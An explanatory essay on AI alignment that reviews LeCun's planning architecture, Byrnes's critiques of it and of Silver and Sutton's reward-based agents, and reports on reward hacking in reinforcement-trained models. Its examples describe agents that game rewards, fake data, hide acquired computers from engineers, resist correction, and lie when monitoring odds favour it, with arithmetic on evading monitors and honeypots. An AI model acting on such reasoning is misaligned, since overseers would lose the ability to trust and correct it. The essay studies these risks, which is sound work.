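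In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says developers make large language models safe only by fine-tuning, meaning further training after the main round. He would instead have the system search, each time it plans, for actions that satisfy the guardrails. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects careful engineering and regulation to make AI about as safe as flying.

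The claim has some merit. Training may give a language model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but an unusual prompt can overcome it. In LeCun's planning cycle, the total for every plan includes a term for nearness to people, however the request was worded.

Some features of LeCun's own design weaken the guarantee. When the actor uses learned shortcuts, it acts without checking the cost, so it respects the guardrails only as well as it has learned to imitate plans that respected them. The configurator can also change the weights on the cost terms. If it lowers the nearness weight from 2 to 1 because a delivery is urgent, the robot squeezes past the person, although nobody has altered the "immutable" term. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the drives hard to control, including the terms that serve as guardrails, and he would rather give the configurator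 more freedom to adjust the critic.

The last weakness is that the agent minimises an estimated cost. A learned world model predicts the states, and a learned critic predicts much of the cost. The agent will therefore pursue whatever its cost module assigns a low cost. Whether that is what the designers wanted depends on how well the fixed terms express their wishes and how accurate the learned predictions are.

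### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, focuses on the intrinsic cost. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work and agrees that the design might lead to kind, controllable machines. But he says this would require an intrinsic cost that nobody knows how to write, and that LeCun's suggestions for it amount to a few sentence fragments.

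Some of the suggested drives would put the machine in conflict with people. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to worry that its owners won't recharge it. It could charm them into recharging it, or make sure it no longer needs their permission. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to worry, since people might hurt it or leave it with nothing new to do.

Suppose the office robot's world model includes doors, and the actor proposes a fourth plan, which is to shut the corridor door while the person is on the other side and then drive to the charger. The extra step delays charging, so the battery costs are 8, 8 and 4, but the nearness cost is always 0, giving a total of 20. With a nearness weight of 1, the robot still squeezes past the person, for a total of 18. With a weight of 2, shutting the person out has the lowest total of any plan. The engineers increased the weight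 to protect people, but the change also makes the robot favor a plan that restricts where people can go.

The designers could add a penalty for shutting doors on people, and that might be enough for this robot, but Byrnes is concerned about machines that can invent technology and think of plans their designers never considered. Leaving out hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't remove the problem either. He thinks an AI may need curiosity to work at all, and that even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

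Byrnes doubts that treating machines well would be enough to make them good colleagues if they had only selfish drives like hunger, pain and curiosity. People with these drives often make excellent colleagues, but most people also have other drives, such as those towards friendship and fairness. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, and kind treatment doesn't reliably make them kind. An AI with only the selfish drives might stop cooperating once cooperation was no longer useful to it.

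### How would anyone write a cost for kindness?

LeCun's list includes social drives, but he doesn't say how to program them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. Engineers would record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether one is praising the robot and whether one is in pain. They would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

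In Byrnes's example of what might satisfy this network, the robot straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they thank it over and over. The robot has company, joy and praise, and no one is in pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do this, and he guesses that some failure of this general type is likely. But he doesn't claim that this outcome is inevitable, since he doesn't seek heroin himself even though it would presumably feel wonderful.

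He describes two ways the method could fail. First, the frozen network might give the wrong score to scenes unlike the ones people rated. In his example, a robot that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own films and discovers that a strange visual texture scores extremely high. Second, the critic might misjudge a plan unlike anything the robot has experienced. These are versions of the outer and inner alignment failures that can make a learned goal differ from what the designer intended.

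Both errors get worse because the planner searches for low costs. Suppose the office robot considers taking the stairs. The first step costs 8 and the resulting fall would cost another 50, but the critic was trained only on corridors and predicts 1. The plan's estimated total is therefore 9, and the planner chooses it over squeezing past, which has a total of 18. If the critic had overestimated the cost instead, the robot would have ignored the stairs without harm. A search for the lowest-cost plan therefore tends to select plans whose costs are underestimated, and it will find more of them if the actor can propose a larger number of unusual plans.

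A reader of Byrnes's critique added that the actor might not learn to minimise what the critic predicts. Something similar happened in the CoinRun agents, whose actor and critic learned different goals. This mismatch would mostly affect LeCun's agent when it acts without planning.

Byrnes mentions one way around both problems. If engineers could read the trained critic well enough to see which plans it rates highly and why, they could correct the machine's motives directly and wouldn't need a perfect intrinsic cost. He also thinks penalising unfamiliar plans might help, but the obvious versions would stop the machine from learning new things or doing research.

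### Fixed rules reading a changing mind

Another reader thought Byrnes had misunderstood the design, because the intrinsic cost gets its input from the perception module and the world model instead of raw video. LeCun's text supports this objection. A strange texture might be less likely to distort a cost computed from the agent's own understanding of a scene.

Byrnes accepted that this could make the first failure less severe, but it creates another problem. The perception module and the world model keep learning, so the internal code for "a person in pain" may change, while the intrinsic cost that reads the code stays fixed. He said he was confused about how this was supposed to work. The code would also be hard for people to label. If the robot detects that someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label for each part of the code depends on which of the two facts it represents.

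Byrnes sees the same problem in the brain and thinks the thought assessors solve it by continually relearning the code. LeCun's design has nothing that clearly does this for the intrinsic cost. Battery level needs little translation because a sensor can measure it, but human distress needs a lot. The fixed terms are therefore harder to write for social drives than for selfish ones.

One reader suggested slowing everything down. Engineers would update the intrinsic cost very cautiously between versions rather than keep it strictly immutable. The world model's most abstract levels would also change so slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, that the safety components and the public could keep up. Slower learning would help with the moving code, but it would give up some of what makes such a machine attractive, and a company with impatient competitors might not accept that. *H-JEPA might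 be technically alignable in a modified form*, a separate reply from 2023, added further suggestions.

Another reader proposed training a network on text and video until it could predict how a typical human would feel in any situation. Byrnes answered that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video can't be queried directly about how somebody feels. Engineers would still have to train it on labelled examples, which is his original method with a better starting point, and he never thought that training the network was the hard part.

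### LeCun's side of the dispute

LeCun comes closest to an answer when he compares AI with aircraft. Engineers built jet engines without first proving them safe, then studied the failures and improved the designs. He expects AI to develop in the same way. Like Hawkins, he also denies that intelligence by itself produces a drive to dominate, but Byrnes's hungry robot could be dangerous without such a drive.

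Byrnes imagines a defender saying that everything in a vision paper is sketchy, so singling out one part is unfair. He replies by comparing the project to a plan for bioengineering a new intelligent species that leaves the species' attitude to humans for later. He thinks the researchers should stop and work on that question first, since solving it might take many years of trial and error, or might be impossible. He often argues that kind machines must be possible because kind people exist, but he doesn't consider the argument strong. For all he knows, a brain becomes kind only by growing up in a human body among other people.

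In 2026 LeCun still saw little danger, telling *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run their agents. He may be right about the sandboxes, but his own proposal relies on guardrails inside the machine, and better sandboxes would not show whether those guardrails work.

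### What exists so far

Engineers have made the most progress on the world model. LeCun proposed making it a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A JEPA predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene or what will happen next, and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2 (2025)* applied this to video. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach a second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the effects of actions. Robot arms in two laboratories used this version to pick up objects and put them down. The survey *World Models (2026)* emphasises that the arms needed no reward and no training for the task.

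The experimenters gave an arm a task by showing it a picture of the result they wanted. The system then planned actions that would bring the scene closer to the picture. This is LeCun's planning cycle with a temporary cost in place of the permanent ones. The system had no equivalent of hunger, curiosity, or discomfort at getting too close to somebody, and no critic that learned from such drives. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can learn much about the physical world by watching and then plan with what it has learned. It did not test the safety claim, because the system lacked the guardrails.

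LeCun left Meta in November 2025, partly because he believes large language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The next month, he and some of the engineers who joined his new company, AMI Labs, published VL-JEPA, which combines vision with language. It has 1.6 billion adjustable parameters and reportedly matches the best models with 2 billion on visual understanding, while needing almost three times fewer decoding operations. That makes it a more efficient world-modelling component, but it doesn't supply any drives.

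AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it had a product or a research result of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research and couldn't release a product in three months like an ordinary AI start-up. It also plans to publish code, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, described a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

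V-JEPA 2 lacks several other parts of the 2022 design, including the configurator and the intrinsic cost. LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and left open how it could learn to break a complex task into smaller goals. An engineer could easily write the intrinsic cost's battery term, but the terms for empathy and submission to humans, on which LeCun's safety claim depends, have still only been described in words. Byrnes warned in 2023 against doing the work in this order, because researchers might learn to build a powerful planner before anyone knew how to make it care about people. LeCun could reply that nobody can test a drive that depends on a world model until that model exists.

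## Agents that learn from experience: what a hand-written reward produces

Engineers have already combined a learned world model with a permanent reward. One of the most successful examples is DreamerV3, an agent that learned on its own to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for every task.

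### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 learns by repeating four steps:

1. It plays the game and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. Its world model learns from these records to turn each image into a short code, and to predict the next code and reward from the current code and the chosen action.
3. The world model starts from a stored situation and generates a short imagined future, in which the actor chooses the actions.
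4. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from each imagined situation, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to more of it.

Suppose an imagined future lasts three steps, with predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the critic estimates that another 2 will follow. Without discounting, the total is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If the critic's estimate at the start was only 2.5, training makes the actor more likely to choose those actions, even though the agent has not acted in the game itself.

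A player who acts at random will almost never get a diamond, which lies deep underground and takes a series of tools to mine. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to making an iron pickaxe and getting the diamond. DreamerV3 learned without recordings of human players and needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, according to Scientific American (2025), whereas expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap reported in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) that a successor, Dreamer 4, was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recorded data. It practised inside its world model instead of in the game.

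DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic, an actor and a reward function, so it resembles the simple picture of the brain quite closely. The biggest difference is how the reward function gets its information. The game keeps an exact record of what the agent is carrying, so a line of code can check whether it has a wooden log. A brain has no such record, so its innate circuits have to work out whether food or a friend is near, using the senses and, on Byrnes's hypothesis, the predictions of the thought assessors.

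DreamerV3 also has no innate reflexes, and its environment contains no people who could praise it or switch it off. It uses imagined futures only for training. When it plays, its actor chooses actions as it has learned to, without comparing plans the way the man at his desk does.

### Rewards from the real world

David Silver led the DeepMind projects behind AlphaGo and MuZero, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that agents of this kind did well in simulators with precise rewards but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. They think agents can now do so, and will become superhuman mainly by learning from the results of their own actions.

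One of their reasons is that useful human data is running out. They point to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to be *grounded*, meaning that they measure the effects of an action. An agent can't discover a good cake that an expert underrates if its reward is the expert's score from reading the recipe, but it can if people eat the cake and report how it tasted. Other possible signals include heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and profit.

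An agent that pursued only one of these signals would not be able to do everything its user might ask. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that computes the reward from many signals according to the user's goal. If the user wanted to improve their fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would also report how satisfied they were. The agent would learn to increase the reward, while a second process used this feedback to adjust the network and increase satisfaction.

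LeCun would fix an agent's basic drives before training and never let them change. Silver and Sutton would let an agent's rewards change, which they see as a safety advantage. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use up the world's resources, its reward would change in response to people's concern before the agent went too far. They also expect slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast an AI could improve itself. But they say perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

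### An agent that raises a bank balance

Byrnes gives an example similar to the profit signal, an agent built to increase a bank balance. He says a machine learning researcher asked to build it would certainly put the balance in the reward function. He expects this to work at first. The agent might cut waste or find new customers, and its owner would be pleased.

A more capable agent would find other ways to increase its reward. Earning $100 from a customer gives a reward of 100, but borrowing $10,000 gives a reward of 10,000 and leaves the owner no richer. The programmer could subtract debts from the reward, but the agent could then sell equipment that the business needs, or hack into the bank's website.

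This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The balance was a good measure of success as long as the agent could raise it only by doing useful work. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that programmers can't get the clever solutions without the loopholes, because both are ways of meeting the target that the programmers hadn't thought of.

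A reader replied to Byrnes that statisticians solved this problem decades ago: the agent should estimate how uncertain it is about a plan's value and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its estimate. A familiar plan estimated at 8, with a standard deviation of 1, would score 8 − 5 = 3. A strange plan estimated at 50, with a standard deviation of 12, would score 50 − 60 = −10. The agent could still test the strange plan on a small scale and adopt it if the uncertainty shrank. This could help an agent that is unsure what its owner wants, but not the bank-balance agent, which can be quite certain that a loan will raise the balance.

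If the agent plans far enough ahead, it may also resist correction. Suppose it can either earn $100 a day, or earn nothing for ten days while it secretly takes control of more computers and then earn $300 a day. The second plan earns more in total only if the balance is counted after day 15.

| Day on which the balance counts | Gain from working as before | Gain from getting computers first |
|---|---|---|
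| 7 | $700 | $0 |
| 15 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 365 | $36,500 | $106,500 |

More computers would help with almost any long-term goal, and so would money or not being switched off. Very different goals therefore tend to require the same intermediate steps, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. If the engineers would take the computers away as soon as they found them, an agent that cares about day 365 also has a reason to hide them, and like the coffee robot, it doesn't need a survival instinct to have one.

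Byrnes says that instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the distant future, typically at least weeks or months away, and so isn't inevitable. Such preferences leave time for an investment to become useful. For example, an agent that cares only about day 7 has no reason to get computers that would become useful only after that.

DeepMind researchers have studied MONA, a method that takes advantage of this. They train the agent to pursue only short-term rewards, and a human overseer judges whether each step makes sense in the long run. Byrnes thinks such agents would achieve too little, and that a less careful company would soon overtake their developers. This is a prediction about competition, so the method could still work for developers who agreed to accept weaker agents.

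Byrnes also points out that people have a mixture of preferences. Someone may want to be rich in ten years and also not want to cheat a friend today, and people like this still built science and a global economy. He thinks a brain-like AGI might have a similar mixture, but nobody has worked out how to produce that mixture.

### Correcting the reward in time

Silver and Sutton could answer the bank-balance example by saying that the owner would complain and the reward would change. Programmers already train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game collected points by spinning in circles. Programmers could respond to this by adding rewards for passing checkpoints along the course.

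Byrnes calls this the "usual agent debugging loop" in his reply to Silver and Sutton, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He expects it to work until agents can plan around it. An agent that foresees a correction might hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. Before then, companies could make a lot of money from increasingly impressive agents without solving the alignment problem. A clumsy attempt at deception might serve as a warning, but Byrnes expects programmers to train away the visible behaviour and think they have fixed the problem.

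He also looks for loopholes in Silver and Sutton's own examples. The fitness agent could force its user to exercise, drug him to make him sleep, or attach his step counter to a paint shaker. An agent that helps someone learn Spanish over five years could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes signs of happiness, an agent could force people to show them.

Suppose the fitness reward is *a* × steps (in thousands) + the user's satisfaction (0 to 10). The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when feedback changes *a*.

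| Plan | Recorded steps (thousands) | Satisfaction | Reward when *a* = 1 | Reward when *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach the user honestly | 8 | 7 | 15 | 7.8 |
| Fake the steps, and the user notices | 40 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Fake the steps, and the user doesn't notice | 40 | 7 | 47 | 11 |

At first, faking steps earns more reward than honest coaching, even if the user notices. He complains, and the network lowers *a* to 0.1. After this correction, honest coaching earns more than detected faking, as Silver and Sutton intended, but undetected faking still earns the most.

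Byrnes imagines the network choosing weights for 100 such signals and compares the possible rewards to a snake pit. He argues that a sophisticated way of choosing between combinations doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. He admits that he is partly guessing how the system would work, because Silver and Sutton describe it only briefly. He also gives examples, rather than a proof, to support his claim that every combination is dangerous.

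Silver and Sutton's approach requires each correction to come before the agent can evade it, though, not that any one combination be safe forever. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent would change course as soon as its paperclips started to cause people distress. This might work well for an agent whose mistakes are obvious and reversible, but it doesn't address an agent that hides the harm.

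Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton predict future AIs' abilities by reasoning about their algorithms, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply to what those AIs will want. That September, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that people worry too much about AI and that some who encourage the worry gain from it. The second claim is about motives, so it doesn't answer a technical objection.

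Silver is more cautious. He has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in the podcast he doesn't claim to have the answers. He has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). In a 2025 interview, Silver described a DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which outperformed those designed by people. Better algorithms would help an agent learn from whatever reward it has, so they make Byrnes's question about the choice of reward more pressing.

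### Learning not to get caught

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in use today would teach a capable agent to conceal its misbehaviour. He calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Rewards based on a bank balance or on human ratings of a chatbot's answers are behaviorist. A curiosity reward isn't, because it depends on how well the agent predicted something. Byrnes thinks human social drives also respond partly to what a person is thinking.

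His argument goes like this:

1. Engineers penalise an agent when they catch it breaking a rule.
2. They can't catch every violation, so breaking rules sometimes pays.
3. Their rewards therefore favour "follow the rules" inconsistently, and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently.
4. Over time, the agent comes to want the second.
5. This desire generalises from small violations to large ones. The agent would like to put a secret copy of itself on the internet, for example, where the copy could gather money and computers to help with almost any goal.

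Byrnes calls this *scheming*, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do something very harmful. His claim is about what the agent would want, so an agent that never got such a chance would still count as a schemer.

The third step depends on whether the agent can tell when nobody is watching. Suppose it gets 1 point for an honest report, 3 for an undetected lie and −10 for a detected one, and that monitors check 950 of every 1,000 reports. If the agent can't tell which reports they check, a lie scores 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 3 = −9.35 points on average, so honesty is much better. If it can always tell, it gets 950 + 50 × 3 = 1,100 points by lying only in the 50 unchecked reports, compared with 1,000 for complete honesty. If it can only guess, a lie scores more on average than an honest report when the agent is at least about 85% sure that nobody will check.

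Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, raised a similar objection. Byrnes had said AI assistants could not monitor an agent perfectly. Shah replied that they don't have to, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. He accused Byrnes of assuming hostile AIs have perfect abilities while helpful ones have flaws. Byrnes then revised his essay to concede that good assistants might keep an agent from becoming much worse. He still thinks the violations they miss would teach the agent to want to get away with things.

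Engineers could also set traps, called honeypots, in which the agent seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Byrnes thinks they should do this as a check, but he doubts it would change what the agent wants. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times learns which escapes fail but still wants to be free, so he will leave if a riot opens the gates.

The comparison to a prisoner is weaker than it looks, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he went to prison. Training shapes an AI's desires from the beginning, so early and frequent traps might prevent it from forming the desire to escape. To rule this out, Byrnes has to show that the agent would already have gained enough from undetected violations to like them.

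The fourth step has critics too. Turner's shard theory treats reward as something that strengthens habits. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. He says it led him to waste thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking. On his view, an agent usually rewarded for honesty might simply become honest. Someone could add that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than the same rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that agents learn exceptions easily when these affect the reward. For example, MuZero could learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

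Shah also questioned the jump from small violations to large ones. He argued that training rewards the results of actions over a limited time, so seizing power should become attractive only if it brings reward within that time. He thought Byrnes should conclude that these reward functions might produce scheming, not that they are certain to. Byrnes answered that people can plan far beyond anything they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. He also compared the AI to a small child who enjoys climbing and then says he wants to go to outer space.

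These examples show that desires can extend well beyond the experiences that produced them, but not that a particular desire will extend to something as extreme as a takeover. Shah's more modest conclusion seems better supported. Byrnes says that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because training often fails to find a strategy that would earn more reward.

Another reader noticed that the argument might also apply to a reward that depends on the agent's thoughts. If the reward function checks for signs of sincerity inside the agent, the agent could learn to produce those signs without being sincere. Byrnes partly agreed.

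### Why language models mostly follow instructions

Language models provide the strongest evidence against this pessimism. If you ask one to remove memory leaks from a program, it usually interprets the request as you intended and repairs the code, even though deleting all of it would also remove the leaks. Developers also train these models with behaviorist rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to give answers that the network rates highly. Byrnes accepts that this hasn't produced models that want to copy themselves and launch coups.

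Byrnes's main explanation is that most of a language model's abilities come from imitating human text. Training makes the model more likely to write the words that people write in the same context, so it picks up much of their ordinary good sense without needing desires of its own. Byrnes treats a chatbot's kindness as real evidence that it isn't secretly indifferent to people, although he mentions exceptions such as prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

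Byrnes contrasts this with an agent that learns only from reward. Suppose it sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The agent learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and it will queue if it wants some. But it doesn't learn to respect queues, so watching Ahmed wouldn't make it unwilling to push in if it could do so safely. People usually feel some pull to behave as others do, which he attributes to innate social drives.

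Byrnes also thinks that training on human feedback is too weak to turn a model into a dangerous planner. Developers limit how much this training can change the model, because otherwise the model may find a meaningless answer that the rating network scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. A brain-like AGI would get its abilities from reinforcement learning, so limiting that training in the same way would make the AGI useless.

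In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that programmers write reward functions in code and can't give an agent instructions in ordinary language. But they could use a language model inside the reward function to judge whether the agent had followed an instruction sensibly. The language model might be a much better judge than a bank balance and could remove many loopholes, but it would have to keep up with an agent that was learning to deceive it. In response to a similar proposal, Byrnes argues that an agent able to fool human judges could also fool a network trained on their judgements.

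### Models trained with more reinforcement learning

If imitation explains why language models behave well, they should behave worse as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities. Developers have begun to test this unintentionally by rewarding models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests.

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that models trained in this way, including OpenAI's o3, had often lied and cheated. He didn't count o3's lies as scheming, because they were obvious and he expected OpenAI to train them away. Because o3 was so easily caught, it is poor evidence for an argument about agents that learn not to get caught. It is better evidence for Goodhart's law, since passing a test is only a proxy for whether a program works.

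One reader took hope from o3 and a similar model from Anthropic, reasoning that if cheating makes models less useful, companies may have to solve the problem before they can build much more powerful ones, and their solutions could make those models safer. Byrnes expects companies to fix the flagrant cheating and leave the cheating that nobody notices. A fall in visible cheating would fit both predictions, so it wouldn't show who was right.

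Theory gives some reason to expect models to seek reward more. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural result of training because it is a simple goal that leads directly to rewarded behaviour. *Physics of RL* (2026) models mathematically when training would favour reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. In that model, more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at the start, because a habit that works in one game may fail in another, while reasoning about what earns reward works in both. This hypothesis comes from a toy model, and nobody has established it by training real systems of different kinds.

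OpenAI agents attacked another company during a test, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that their main aim seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. We would expect agents to take an interest in the scorer if Byrnes's argument is right, but an agent might also study a scorer to find out what its task requires.

These agents began by imitating human text, and they have no set of innate drives that evaluates their thoughts as they plan, so they differ from the two-part design Byrnes proposes for the brain. Their behaviour can show whether strong reinforcement learning weakens the good habits a model learned from people, but it can't show what an agent would want if it had never learned by imitation.

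## Two proposals for the reward function: social drives and learned concepts

If a brain-like AGI doesn't pick up good habits by imitating people, its programmers will need a reward function that makes it care about people. The function would have to respond to how people are doing, which no sensor measures. The AGI would detect that a friend is in trouble through its world model, which it learns from scratch. Byrnes compares the contents of such a model to unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One of these patterns may represent the friend's distress, but the programmers will have written the reward function before that pattern exists.

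This is an example of the *symbol grounding problem*, which also arises in people. A woman may be delighted when Jun tells her that Xiu thinks she's cute, even though her genes contain no information about Jun or Xiu.

Byrnes has explored two solutions. Engineers could copy the innate drives that make people care about one another, or find the right pattern in the machine's world model and attach a value to it directly.

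### Why sympathy might need its own circuit

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes that a learner might develop sympathy without any special circuit. An agent learns that its own injuries are bad, and since other people's injuries are similar, it might come to treat those as bad too.

Byrnes doubts that such sympathy would last. The agent feels no pain when another person gets hurt, so its critic would gradually correct the value of that injury towards 0, just as MuZero would lose its accidental preferences if it never got a reward.

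The same thing could happen with fear. If an innate circuit punished only the sight of a spider, a person who saw one could feel better by closing her eyes. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says the brain avoids this because thoughts can trigger the innate reaction itself. Knowing that a spider is nearby produces a real punishment through the thought assessors, so the learned value doesn't fade.

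One experiment suggests that ordinary learning influences whom we care about. USC Dornsife reports that participants came to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to rewards the participants received. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped. However, the participants already had whatever social drives people are born with, so we can't tell whether learning would have been enough without them. Byrnes's theory also allows for the result, since he suggests that people who bring us good things come to count as friends.

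### How a circuit could detect someone else's feelings

Byrnes proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. A thought assessor learns to predict this signal, so later the mere thought of a friend can switch it on.
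3. The signal turns attention away from the sensations of one's own body for a fraction of a second, while other reflexes direct it to the person.
4. The cortex has learned models of bodily feelings, which normally have to match what the body is feeling. During this gap they can match whatever else is in mind, so they settle on how the other person seems to feel.
5. Another assessor, trained on one's own pleasure and displeasure, takes these models as input and predicts, say, displeasure.
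6. An innate circuit receives this prediction while the "thinking of a person" signal is on, and treats the displeasure as the other person's.

The genes don't have to specify which cells represent the friend. But step 5 would stop working if the assessor kept learning during the gap, because it would learn that other people's feelings don't predict one's own. So Byrnes proposes that this assessor learns only when attention is on one's own body.

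In his example, an employee has a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One assessor learns that talking to her is stressful and predicts stress whenever she approaches. Another, trained only on the employee's own bodily feelings, responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. On this account, social drives can respond directly to what Zoe feels but not to what she sees or thinks, because an innate circuit can use a signal for pain but not the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

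Two other quantities affect the reaction. One measures whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and the other is arousal, which measures how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives no formula, but suppose the circuit simply multiplies:

reward = friendship × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

If a friendly neighbour seems unhappy, the reward might be 1 × 0.3 × (−0.8) = −0.24. An equally unhappy and equally friendly boss matters more, so the reward might be 1 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72. For an enemy who is as important and as unhappy as the boss but has a friendship value of −1, the reward would be +0.72, so the enemy's unhappiness would feel good.

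Byrnes is confident about the detectors and assessors, fairly optimistic about the shifts of attention, and much less sure of the final circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, he says that the cells for friend and enemy are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". The shift of attention in step 3 is especially hard to check. Byrnes thinks people rarely notice such short gaps, so introspection, which supports much of his other work on motivation, can't help much here.

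### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In 2025 Byrnes divided the rewards from this circuit into four kinds.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy reward*: you want them to be happy | *Approval reward*: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation reward*: you want to pick a fight |

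Approval reward doesn't need a separate circuit. People react strongly when someone makes eye contact with them or comes up to say hello, and that person is usually thinking about them at the time. The existing circuit therefore often rewards people for being the subject of someone else's pleasant thoughts.

People can also get a weaker version of this reward by imagining a friend's approval. In a passage reprinted in *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. He thinks this feeling is sometimes called pride. It could explain why someone behaves honestly when nobody is watching.

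Sympathy reward also has less attractive effects. Seeing another person suffer is unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks people relieve that feeling by helping, but also by looking away, by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not really a person. People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, as when somebody worries about a teddy bear's welfare. And sympathy reward gives people some motive to make others happy against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into a friend's drink, though Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops them.

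A reader of *Social drives 1* doubted that people simply switch from finding someone's suffering bad to finding it good when that person is an enemy. In a survey in Afghanistan, 65% of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. This result is hard to explain with a simple switch, although respondents might not act as they said they would, and a rule of war or religion could lead to the same answer without sympathy. Byrnes's theory can partly account for such cases because he thinks the same person can seem like a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what we notice about them.

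### Where norms come from

Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people follow norms and punish those who break them. A reader accepted the explanation for following norms but questioned the one for punishment. The reader's objection was that if nobody had ever punished dishonesty, nobody would know that punishing it was a way to look honest, so the desire for approval could not have started the punishment.

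Byrnes replied with a story about two sisters. Alice wants pizza and Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth keeps pushing for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from many such scenes that people get angry about what they dislike. Later, Carol can show her friend Doris that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out in detail how Alice comes to treat Beth as an enemy.

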